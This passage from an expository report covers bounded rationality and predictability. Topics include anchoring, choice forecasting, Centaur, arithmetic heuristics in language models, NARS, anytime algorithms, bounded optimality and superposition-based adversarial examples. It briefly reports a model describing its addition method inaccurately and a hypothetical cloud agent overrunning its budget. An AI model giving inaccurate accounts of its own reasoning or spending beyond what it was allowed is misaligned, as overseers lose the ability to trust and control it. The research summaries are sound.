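Less-is-more effects depend on data being scarce. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 trained on more text than someone could speak in 5,000 years. With that much data, there is little reason to expect training to settle on a few simple rules.

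### Counting the cost of thinking

Resource rationality is the idea that a good way of thinking makes the best use of limited computation. It chooses the way of thinking with the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting decision − cost of the computation

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that models in which people get the best results they can for themselves with limited computation can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. The best-tested example is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from an anchor and adjust too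 little.

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) showed that adjusting an initial guess too little can be the best policy. In their model, a person starts with a guess, called the anchor, and repeatedly considers small random changes to it, usually accepting those that make it more plausible. After enough steps, the anchor would no longer affect the answer. But each step takes time, and the guess becomes fairly accurate long before the anchor stops mattering, so it can be better to stop while the guess is still too close to the anchor.

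As a simplified example, suppose a first guess is probably 10 minutes off, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and every minute of error deducts 10 points. The first step saves 20 points, and each later step saves less than the one before. If each step deducts 5 points, the best choice is to take seven steps, which leaves an error of 2.1 minutes. If each step deducts 10 points, the best choice is to take four, which leaves an error of 4.1 minutes. The model therefore predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for time is higher and more when the penalty for error is higher.

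Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Thirty people recruited online saw examples of when a bus had left and then predicted its departure on other days. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither. The researchers excluded six people who had misunderstood the task. They inferred the starting guess from the pattern of answers, and measured how much of the distance from there to the correct answer people covered:

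| | Errors free | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both effects went in the predicted direction. In a second experiment the researchers supplied the starting number themselves and again confirmed both predictions.

The percentages probably exaggerate how far people fell short. Bus delays are partly random, so even the best possible forecaster would predict less extreme delays than those that occurred, and would seem to have adjusted too little. This doesn't explain the differences between the four conditions, because the researchers randomly assigned delay patterns to conditions.

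Anchoring is thus a bias that comes from limited time, and a forecaster who knows the anchor and how pressed for time the person is can predict the bias's direction and whether it will grow or shrink. The model adjusts in random steps, so the forecaster can't predict a single answer exactly. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) list further evidence in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. Time pressure, distraction and alcohol all reduce adjustment when people generate their own anchors. Paying people for accuracy has a less regular effect, and has often failed to reduce the bias when someone else supplied the anchor.

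Knowing a system's limits can also help predict an individual's behaviour. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated agents that forgot things at different rates as they navigated a maze. Their program estimated an agent's rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 observed steps. They gave it the maze and the type of memory failure in advance, information that an observer of real people usually would not have.

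### How predictable people are

People are the only known general intelligence with tightly limited computation, and when they solve a Rubik's cube, this limit makes their behaviour easier to predict. Griffiths compares how people and computers solve the cube. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by consulting a huge table of shortest solutions. The fastest people use methods that take around 50 moves, but these methods fit in a short booklet and go through recognisable stages, such as completing one side. An onlooker who has read the booklet can often tell what a person will do next, whereas the computer's moves don't follow recognisable stages.

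The 2021 experiment by Peterson and colleagues is the largest test of how well people's risky choices can be forecast. It used 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles, and had 14,711 participants according to *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests that reuses the data. In a typical problem, one machine has a 95 per cent chance of paying $26 and otherwise loses the player $1, while the other has a 95 per cent chance of paying $21 and otherwise pays $23. The first machine pays more on average but carries a small risk of losing money.

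Peterson and colleagues measured how often a model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose, on problems that had not been used to fit it. In expected utility theory, people weight each pay-off's subjective value by its probability. Prospect theory adds that they distort the probabilities. The researchers fitted flexible versions of both theories, along with a "mixture of theories" that switches between value and probability functions depending on the two gambles.

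| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.8% |

Short formulas come close to these figures. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used an automatic search to find a version of prospect theory that reached 82.4 per cent on the same dataset. The mixture beats any single theory, which suggests that people change their approach from one problem to another, but a forecaster who ignores this loses only about two percentage points.

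It is easier to predict what most people will choose than what one person will choose. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) ran a forecasting contest, described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. They scored each model by how many people an observer would have to watch before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winning model's score was 23.7 people.

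On the problems where people got no feedback, the priority heuristic, a rule for gambles that works much like take-the-best, scored 0.57. Prospect theory scored 0.97 when used to predict one definite choice and 7.24 when used to predict probabilities. People in general evidently don't follow one fixed rule, and forecasts of their choices have to allow for variation.

That variation depends partly on how hard the problem is. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 simple two-player games. They scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0 per cent and a neural network gets 100 per cent. The standard theory, which assumes perfectly rational players, scored 22 per cent. A model of players who have limited foresight, make random errors and dislike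 risk scored 82 per cent. Letting the amount of error and the depth of reasoning vary from game to game raised the score to 97 per cent.

People chose more erratically in complex games, where the best reply is harder to work out, which supports the argument from resource constraints. But the increase in error was predictable. The researchers built an index of complexity from features of the games, and in a new experiment the index correlated modestly with how long people took and how unsure they felt.

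### Centaur

Binz and colleagues tried to predict behaviour across much of experimental psychology with a single model. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and described the experiments and choices in ordinary language. They then used these descriptions to train Centaur, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, holding back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

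Centaur predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments that compared them. It assigned a geometric average probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Guessing would score below 50 per cent, because some experiments offered more than two options. Centaur also predicted better than the specialised models when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added an option to it.

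In one experiment, people chose between two products using yes-or-no ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues found that a weighted average of take-the-best and simple counting predicted the choices as well as Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model. A person following this mixture gives the most reliable expert the most weight, but several weaker experts can sometimes outvote that expert.

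Critics doubt that Centaur responds to the tasks at all. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer J every time. A model that followed the order would have stopped resembling the human participants, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised models did. Its predictions were even better with the real instructions, so it doesn't ignore instructions completely.

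A forecaster can legitimately use habits in people's choices to make predictions. Relying on these habits becomes a problem when there is no record of earlier choices, or when new instructions change what people do.

Critics cited by *Science* (2025) also noted that Centaur recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such implausible behaviour to the model's lack of basic human constraints. If so, a better forecasting model would have to include people's limited memory, which is part of what makes their behaviour predictable. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought. That is a serious fault in a psychological theory, but it matters less in a forecasting tool.

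### Heuristics inside language models

Language models also contain heuristics, but these come from training and were not written by people. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. It looks at individual neurons, which are numbers inside a model that become large when the input fits some pattern. In Llama3-8B, the model it studies most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get most of the problems right.

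Most of these neurons act as simple rules. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but many weak ones together can. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another does so for 140 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8. The correct answer, 158, is the only number whose score all three raise.

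Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these rules by removing the neurons that implement them. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. The model still got many of these sums right because other rules also covered them. Removing neurons from several of the rules that applied to a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons at random.

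The researchers could therefore tell which neurons mattered for a sum, but explaining the mistakes was harder. On average, the sums the model got wrong matched more rules than those it got right, although the researchers had suspected that it failed where too few rules applied. But in the sums it got wrong, the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. To foresee a mistake, an analyst would need to know how strongly every rule responds to the particular numbers.

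In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. A user who relied on that explanation to predict the model's mistakes would have expected the wrong kind.

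Lack of computation doesn't explain these heuristics. Llama3-8B performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each word or number it produces, while subtracting three-digit numbers by the school method takes about a dozen steps. The model uses a collection of rules because training produced them, even though an exact method would need far less computation. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models reading numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

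Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Hu and colleagues examined whether these models use this effort sensibly. They used a puzzle that is like a panel of switches and a lamp. Two of the switches control the lamp according to a known rule, and the model has to find them from a record of trials. It can test each pair against the whole record, or go through the trials one by one and rule out pairs that don't fit.

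How many pairs of switches the model can rule out after one trial depends on the rule for lighting the lamp. With 16 switches, there are 120 possible pairs. Suppose the lamp lights in a trial with eight switches on. If the rule requires both switches in the pair to be on, only 28 pairs remain. If it requires exactly one to be on, 64 remain.

Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such puzzles to two pairs of models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. With few switches, the models mostly tested pairs. With more switches, they moved towards ruling pairs out. This shift was smaller when the lamp needed exactly one switch on, and the Qwen models then hardly shifted at all. The models also wrote more on harder puzzles. Hu and colleagues concluded that resource rationality can emerge without any explicit reward for saving computation.

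The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the models changed strategy in a sensible direction. Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether a different amount of reasoning would have given a better balance of accuracy and computation, and they acknowledge that longer reasoning may reflect difficulty keeping track of intermediate results. Their best statistical model, which used the number of possible pairs and the number of trials, had a pseudo-R² of only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect fit. Puzzle size therefore helps to forecast how often models will use each strategy, but it is a poor guide to what a model will do on a particular puzzle. Part of this uncertainty may come from the measurement, since Hu and colleagues identified the strategies using another language model, whose labels matched human ones 86 per cent of the time.

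### One known rule and thousands of learned ones

A forecaster can foresee the errors of take-the-best because its list of clues is short. The corresponding list for arithmetic in Llama3-8B has about 3,200 neurons for each operation, and which of them matter depends on the context. About 45 per cent of the neurons that are important for one operation are not important for any other, so changing a minus sign to a plus makes the model use a partly different set of rules.

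However, a forecaster doesn't always need to know every rule. If a system chooses the answer that most of its 100 equally weighted rules support, and 90 of them support A, someone who is wrong about 20 of the rules will still predict A. If the split is 52 to 48, being wrong about three can lead to the wrong prediction. A system with thousands of heuristics can therefore be very predictable on tasks where a large majority of them support the same answer, and hard to predict where they are almost evenly split.

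Statistical prediction from past tests works for familiar kinds of task, but an unusual request may trigger a combination of rules that no test has covered. Giving the system more computation wouldn't necessarily make its behaviour easier to predict, because it could still have the same rules.

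## How a system rations its time and memory

A system with a limited computation budget has to divide it among its tasks. It can do this as it runs, depending on what else it has to do, or follow a plan that someone worked out beforehand. Wang's reasoning system NARS divides its budget as it runs.

### How NARS divides its time

Users give NARS tasks, which are statements to absorb, questions to answer or goals to achieve. In *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, Wang explains that each task has a priority between 0 and 1 and gets processing time in proportion to it. A task with priority 0.8 gets twice as many steps as one with priority 0.4, but the lower-priority task would get every step if it were alone in the system. A task's priority alone therefore doesn't determine when NARS will finish it.

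Priorities fall over time, at a rate that depends on a second number called durability. If nothing else changes, a task with priority u and durability d has priority u × d after one period and u × d² after two. Its expected total time is proportional to −u / ln d, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an urgent task starts with priority 0.9 and durability 0.5, and a more durable one with 0.3 and 0.9. The urgent task gets three times as much time at first, but after two periods the durable one has slightly higher priority, and in the long run it gets more than twice as much time.

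NARS keeps its tasks and beliefs in fixed-size containers called bags. It draws items by lottery, with each item's chance proportional to its priority. When a bag is full, NARS throws out the item with the lowest priority to make room for a new one, which Wang calls absolute forgetting. In relative forgetting, an item stays in the bag but has such a low priority that NARS hardly ever draws it. According to *Memory and Control*, Wang's course notes, each bag operation takes a small, constant amount of time.

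The whole memory is a bag of concepts, and each concept has its own bags of tasks and beliefs. The statement that a dove is a kind of bird, for example, belongs under both "dove" and "bird". NARS repeats this cycle until a user stops it:

1. Sort any new tasks into the concepts they mention.
2. Draw a concept, then draw a task and a belief from it.
3. Apply whichever inference rule fits the task and the belief.
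4. Adjust the priorities of all three items and put them back. A belief that has just helped gains priority, and a question that has just received a good answer loses some.
5. Treat the conclusions as new tasks, and report any that answers a user's question better than earlier answers did.

NARS reports the first answer it finds and reports again if it finds a better one. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that NARS stops working on a task when the task loses the competition for resources, whatever solution it has reached by then. A busy system may drop a question before finding any answer.

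### One question, three answers

Suppose someone asks such a system how often the 7.40 train runs on time. It has two records, in which the train was on time on 3 of 4 days this month and 3 of 15 days last winter. NARS describes the evidence for a belief with two numbers. Frequency is the share of observations that support the belief. Confidence is n / (n + 1), where n is the number of observations, so it approaches 1 as evidence accumulates.

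For simplicity, suppose the system always draws the belief with the highest priority. On a busy day it has time to consult only one record. This will be the one it used for a recent question, because using a belief raises its priority. On a quiet day it has time to consult both and pool them.

| Situation | Evidence used | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, after a question about this month | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
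| Busy, after a question about last winter | 3 of 15 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Quiet | 6 of 19 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The system has the same knowledge in all three cases. With ample time it would always consult both records and answer 32 per cent, so its answer depends on load and on earlier questions because it lacks time. Here the argument from resource constraints is right about output prediction. More computation would not remove every effect of history, since a month of punctual trains should change the answer of any system that learns.

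NARS also creates tasks for itself. If a question leads to two sub-questions and answering the first is enough, NARS may still be working on the second after it has forgotten the original question. Wang considers this useful, because similar questions may come up later. But after a while, the system will spend some of its time on tasks only remotely related to anything a user asked for. Goertzel suspected that systems drift if they don't constantly refer back to explicit goals, and this is one way that could happen.

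Other parts of its behaviour are easy to guarantee. Each step takes roughly constant time, the bags never exceed their capacity, and a very hard question can't stall the system because the question's priority keeps falling. Wang also expects an answer's confidence to rise as NARS spends more time on it. But high confidence means only that the answer is based on a lot of evidence. In the train example, the second answer has a confidence of 0.94 but leaves out everything that happened this month.

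Designers could also make the system's answers repeatable by restoring the same memory before every question and allowing a fixed number of steps, but the system would then no longer learn from the questions it answered. Conventional programs work much like this, and Wang agrees that they are better for problems they have enough knowledge and resources to solve.

A machine that acts in the physical world has even less time. In 2013 Helgi Helgason and colleagues, including Wang, argued that standard decision theory and search rely on simplifications that don't hold in the real world, such as assuming that every possible future action can be checked. They proposed predictive heuristics, which use forecasts to guide the choice of action. For example, a cleaning robot that detects footsteps might predict that someone is about to come in, and first consider ways of clearing the doorway. It can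 compare more of them if the person is walking slowly, so it might move differently for a slow walker than for a fast one.

### Deciding whether to keep thinking

The other approach is to plan how much computation a decision deserves. In rational metareasoning, a system estimates the value of each computation it could do next:

value of computation = expected gain from choosing a better action − cost of the computation

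The system keeps thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and acts when none does. The formula for this value resembles the one for resource rationality, but here the system itself uses it to decide what to compute next.

Suppose a driver can take the main road, which takes 40 minutes, or a back road, which is equally likely to take 30 or 60. Without more information, she should take the main road. If she checks the traffic first, she will take the back road when it is clear and the main road otherwise, for an average of 35 minutes. Checking saves 5 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes 2 minutes but not if it takes 6. If the back road always took between 42 and 48 minutes, checking would waste time, because no result could change her decision.

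Someone who knows a system's estimates of what a computation is worth can predict whether the system will carry it out. But making those estimates also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. Practical systems therefore use approximations, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, and these aren't guaranteed to be the best available. Wang adds that planning depends on good expectations, so a plan made beforehand is of little use if a system learns most of what it needs to know while working on the problem.

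### Algorithms that can stop early

An anytime algorithm gives better answers the longer it runs. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, distinguish two kinds. An interruptible algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone stops it. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, and may have no answer if someone stops it early. A portrait painter works like an interruptible algorithm if she sketches the whole face and then adds detail. If she instead plans an hour's work and finishes the picture from left to right, she works like a contract algorithm, and stopping her early would leave part of the face unpainted.

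A performance profile shows how the quality of an algorithm's answer depends on its running time. A route planner might come within 30 per cent of the shortest route after one second and within 5 per cent after a minute. The profile is a form of outcome prediction, because it forecasts how good the route will be but not which streets it will use. It also helps engineers divide time among the parts of a larger system, such as a robot that must recognise an obstacle and then plan a way around it. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for controlling such systems. The forecasts are approximate because, as Bernstein and colleagues note, the profile for a particular problem is generally unknown.

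Contract algorithms are often easier to write, but in many situations nobody knows the deadline. Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, showed how to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The method is to run it for 1 second, then start again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on, always keeping the answer from the last completed run. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run finishes, because all the time spent on that run is lost:

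| Interruption just before | Longest completed run | Total time ÷ longest run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 second | 3 |
| 7 seconds | 2 seconds | 3.5 |
| 15 seconds | 4 seconds | 3.75 |
| 31 seconds | 8 seconds | 3.875 |

The ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it. So if the interruption comes after the first second, the user gets an answer at least as good as the contract algorithm would have given with a quarter of the elapsed time. Zilberstein et al. proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no other sequence of runs on a single processor can improve on this factor of four.

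With more processors the factor is smaller. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible factor for m processors is

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m

This gives 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and about 1.9 for four, and it approaches 1 as the number grows.

These are full property guarantees. They assume nothing about the deadline, but they do assume that a longer contract never gives a worse answer. They guarantee only the quality of the answer. A route planner interrupted at 14.9 seconds returns the result of its 4-second run, and one interrupted at 15.1 seconds returns the result of its 8-second run, which may use entirely different streets. On a busy computer, the planner completes fewer runs in the same time and may again return a different route. Engineers can remove this dependence on load by setting the deadline in steps instead of seconds, but then the user can't be sure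 how long the answer will take.

### Bounded optimality

Metareasoning looks for the best computation to do next, which raises the problem of how much computation to spend on looking. Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by comparing whole programs. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of all programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the average score of program l when it runs on M in a given set of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

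l* = the l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, takes the best possible actions whether or not any program could work them out in time. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with tournament chess. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but run out of time and lose every game. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best average result under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

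To find a program and prove it bounded-optimal, they turned to a much simpler agent, a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has several reading rules, each with a known running time and average quality. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current letter by the best rule it has completed, or rejects the letter if it has completed none.

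If the next letter comes at a known time, the best program is the single most accurate rule that can finish by then. If each second of thinking lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after that deduction. If the next letter comes at a random moment, a sequence of rules can be better than any single rule. Russell and Subramanian give methods for finding the best sequence, and these methods are fast for some common patterns of arrival.

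In one of their examples, a fast rule has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, a medium rule has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and a slow rule has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. This table shows the quality of the available answer for several programs:

| Program | Deadline at 0–2 s | 2–5 s | 5–7 s | 7–10 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
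| Slow rule | none | none | none | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Medium rule | none | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fast rule, then medium | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

No list of these rules averages more than 0.25, so the last two programs are both bounded-optimal, but they behave differently. If the deadline falls after 3 seconds, one has a weak answer and the other has none. If it falls after 6 seconds, the first still has its weak answer and the other has a better one. Someone who knows only that the agent is bounded-optimal can predict its average score but not what it will do with a particular letter.

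Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of codes correctly, and that letters arrive at random intervals. The best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent at the most productive speed, around six letters a minute, without any extra hardware. When they made the arrival times more irregular while keeping the average at 20 seconds, the sequence performed almost as well as before, because a quick network provides an answer if the next letter is early and slower networks improve on it if the letter is late. In this respect, changes in circumstances have little effect on how well a system performs if it plans for interruptions.

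Designers don't need to know how often letters arrive. Russell and Subramanian used the doubling trick again to build a single program that, on a machine four times faster, does at least as well as the best program for any pattern of deadlines. In the example with three rules, it runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4 and 8. No rule fits into 1 second, so it runs the fast rule twice and then the slow one. On the faster machine this takes 2.75 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.7, while the bounded-optimal programs on the slower machine never get above 0.5.

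These theorems cover a very narrow class of agents. Sorting one letter has no effect on the next, and the machine can't divide a rule into smaller steps, change its list of rules or choose a different rule after looking at the letter. Russell and Subramanian allow the rules to come from training, but the training happens before the machine starts work. If each trained rule is close to the best for its running time, and its estimated quality is close to its true quality, the program is probably close to optimal.

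They acknowledged that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve for more complex agents. If an agent learns while it works and its program is too small to hold everything useful, they expected there might be no stable best program, and the agent would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete. This is close to Wang's view of open systems. The proofs therefore show that limited computation is compatible with fixed, well-understood behaviour, but only for agents whose tasks stay the same.

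### Where language models fit

Current language models combine features of both approaches. A model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text through the same number of layers, whether the next word is obvious or requires difficult reasoning. Longer texts require more computation per token because the model looks back over more text, but the increase is slow. For Llama3-8B, 8,000 tokens of earlier text add roughly a quarter to the basic 16 billion operations per token.

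A model uses about the same amount of computation for each token, so a user can predict quite accurately how much the next token will take without knowing what it will be. A hard problem can't hold up the system, but it doesn't get extra computation either. When a model must multiply two twelve-digit numbers and answer immediately, it has about as much computation per token as when it multiplies two by three, so an observer can expect more mistakes on the longer multiplication.

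Models that reason in writing before they answer can spend more computation on harder problems. They usually stop reasoning when they produce a token that marks the end. Training shapes when this happens, but the model need not explicitly estimate whether more thinking is worthwhile. The length of the reasoning is therefore hard to predict exactly. A developer can set a maximum number of tokens, which limits the computation but doesn't guarantee an answer. If the limit cuts the model off mid-calculation, the user may get nothing useful, as with a contract algorithm stopped early.

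A developer could apply Russell and Zilberstein's construction by running a language model with limits of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and then 8,000 tokens and keeping the latest answer. The construction is guaranteed to match the quality of a single run in at most four times the time, but only if answers don't get worse with more reasoning, and nobody has proved this for language models.

Memory is limited too. A model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation grows too long, the software around the model may drop the oldest messages, so a user who knows the limit can tell when an instruction from the beginning has gone. Other software has the model summarise the earlier messages, which can preserve an important instruction, but the user has to guess what the summary will leave out. NARS forgets its lowest-priority items first, which can also preserve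 what is important but is similarly hard to predict from outside.

Language models depend less on history than NARS does in one important way. Using a model doesn't normally change its parameters, so a stranger's question about winter trains won't affect the next user's answer. (Server load can affect a model's output slightly, for hardware reasons.) Earlier messages in the same conversation do affect the answer, but the user can see, save and resend them, which is much easier than reconstructing the priorities of everything in a NARS memory.

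This advantage shrinks when developers turn a model into an agent that keeps notes between sessions and acts on its own. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, says that a process executes a program whereas an agent pursues a goal. Engineers can inspect a fixed plan before a system runs, but an agent makes its plan while running, so they can inspect only the system that will produce the plan. Wang said much the same of NARS, whose design has little in common with a language model's.

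Foster's example is an agent that looks after a company's cloud computers. It notices a fault, starts extra machines and runs paid diagnostic tools, and the company discovers the expense only after the agent has exceeded its budget. An ordinary limit that stops the program when the money runs out may act too late or interrupt a delicate operation. An agent stopped while moving a database, for example, might have shut down the old copy but not yet started the new one. Foster therefore calls for controls that predict the cost of an action before the agent takes it, and for agents that simplify their approach as the budget runs down.

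Such controls would make spending more predictable, but they could make the agent's actions less so. An agent that economises when money is short will treat the same fault differently at the start and end of the month, much as NARS gives different answers on busy and quiet days. The company could avoid this by giving the agent a separate budget for each fault, large enough to finish the usual repairs. Some of the money would then go unused, and a person would still have to handle unusually difficult faults.

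## Small models and sensitivity to small changes

A computation budget also limits the size of a model, because a computer has to store every parameter (a number set by training) and calculate with it. A model with too few parameters may be unstable, so that a tiny change in its input produces a very different output. In the best-known case, an attacker can alter the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image classifier mistakes a truck for a car. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

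### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model which closely fits a lot of noisy data must be sensitive somewhere. They measured sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. For a mountain path, this would be the gradient at the steepest point. If a model with p parameters fits n examples of d numbers each, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

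sensitivity ≥ √(nd / p)

Bubeck and Sellke applied this to MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. But the pixels of a digit don't vary independently, and a much shorter description can capture most of the differences between images. The length of that description is the effective dimension, which Bubeck and Sellke took to be between 15 and 150. The table shows the minimum sensitivity for each choice of d:

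| Parameters | d = 784 | d = 150 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 1.7 | below 1 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | below 1 | below 1 |

With the corrected dimension, a smooth model needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments on MNIST, networks trained to resist attacks went from about 10 per cent accuracy under attack to about 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95 per cent at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison highly speculative, but their estimate is closer to these results than the old rule of thumb of one parameter per example, which would suggest tens of thousands.

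The formula reflects how much a smooth model has to store. A model can fit every image smoothly by recording its position and putting a gentle bump there, with the height set by the label. This takes 785 numbers per image, or about 47 million in total. A smaller model could record a summary of 49 numbers per image, which takes about 3 million. But the summaries are about four times closer together than the full images, so the bumps have to be about four times steeper. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem implies that no other design of the same size can be much smoother.

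The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them closely enough to reproduce some of it, which a developer can avoid by stopping training early. It also assumes that the parameters aren't astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the inputs, as it does on random points on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without isoperimetry, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

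Even where the law applies, it concerns only the model's steepest point. A model can satisfy it and still be almost flat nearly everywhere, so it may behave stably on ordinary inputs and fail only when someone searches for a weakness. The law therefore matters less to a user with typical inputs than to a bank whose customers include fraudsters.

### Features that share neurons

A shortage of neurons could cause this kind of weakness through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog or the use of French, and the network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so to represent more than two features with them, the network has to let the directions overlap, which makes the features interfere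 with each other.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a very small network could store five features in two neurons when each feature was present in only about one input in ten. The network arranged the features' directions like the points of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one feature also picks up 31 per cent of each neighbour. If the network ignores readings up to 0.31, one neighbour alone causes no error, but two together give a reading of 0.62, and the network detects a feature that isn't there. If features occur independently, both neighbours of a given feature appear together in only about one input in a hundred, but an attacker can add both deliberately.

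As superposition formed in these networks, their vulnerability to small attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per neuron. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 neurons, and found that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they compared most closely, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. They had only indirect evidence for ResNet18, a real image classifier. A second network could reconstruct the activity of robust versions more accurately than that of ordinary ones,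 which they took as a sign of less superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the arrangement of features to calculate which small change should do the most damage, then ran a standard attack program to search for one. The two changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave a small network as many dimensions as it had classes to distinguish, the features no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

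Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the last stage of image classifiers trained on ten kinds of object. With two dimensions at that stage, the overlap between classes predicted the side effects of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Classifiers with the wider stage were still vulnerable, so they concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

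Their results also show that someone who knows how a small network has arranged its features can work out which tiny changes will alter its answer. In their small networks, attacks designed for one model succeeded on another 98 per cent of the time when the training data had forced both to arrange their features the same way, and 5 per cent of the time when the arrangements were free to differ.

Nobody has a complete list of features for large networks, which makes the theory hard to test. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that it is unresolved how common this mechanism is in practice. They noted that Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently, found that the number sometimes rises as a network becomes more robust. Barsbey (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*,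 did not count features but reached the related conclusion that networks whose structure makes them easy to compress can have a few extremely sensitive directions, which attackers can exploit.

### When a stable model is too hard to find

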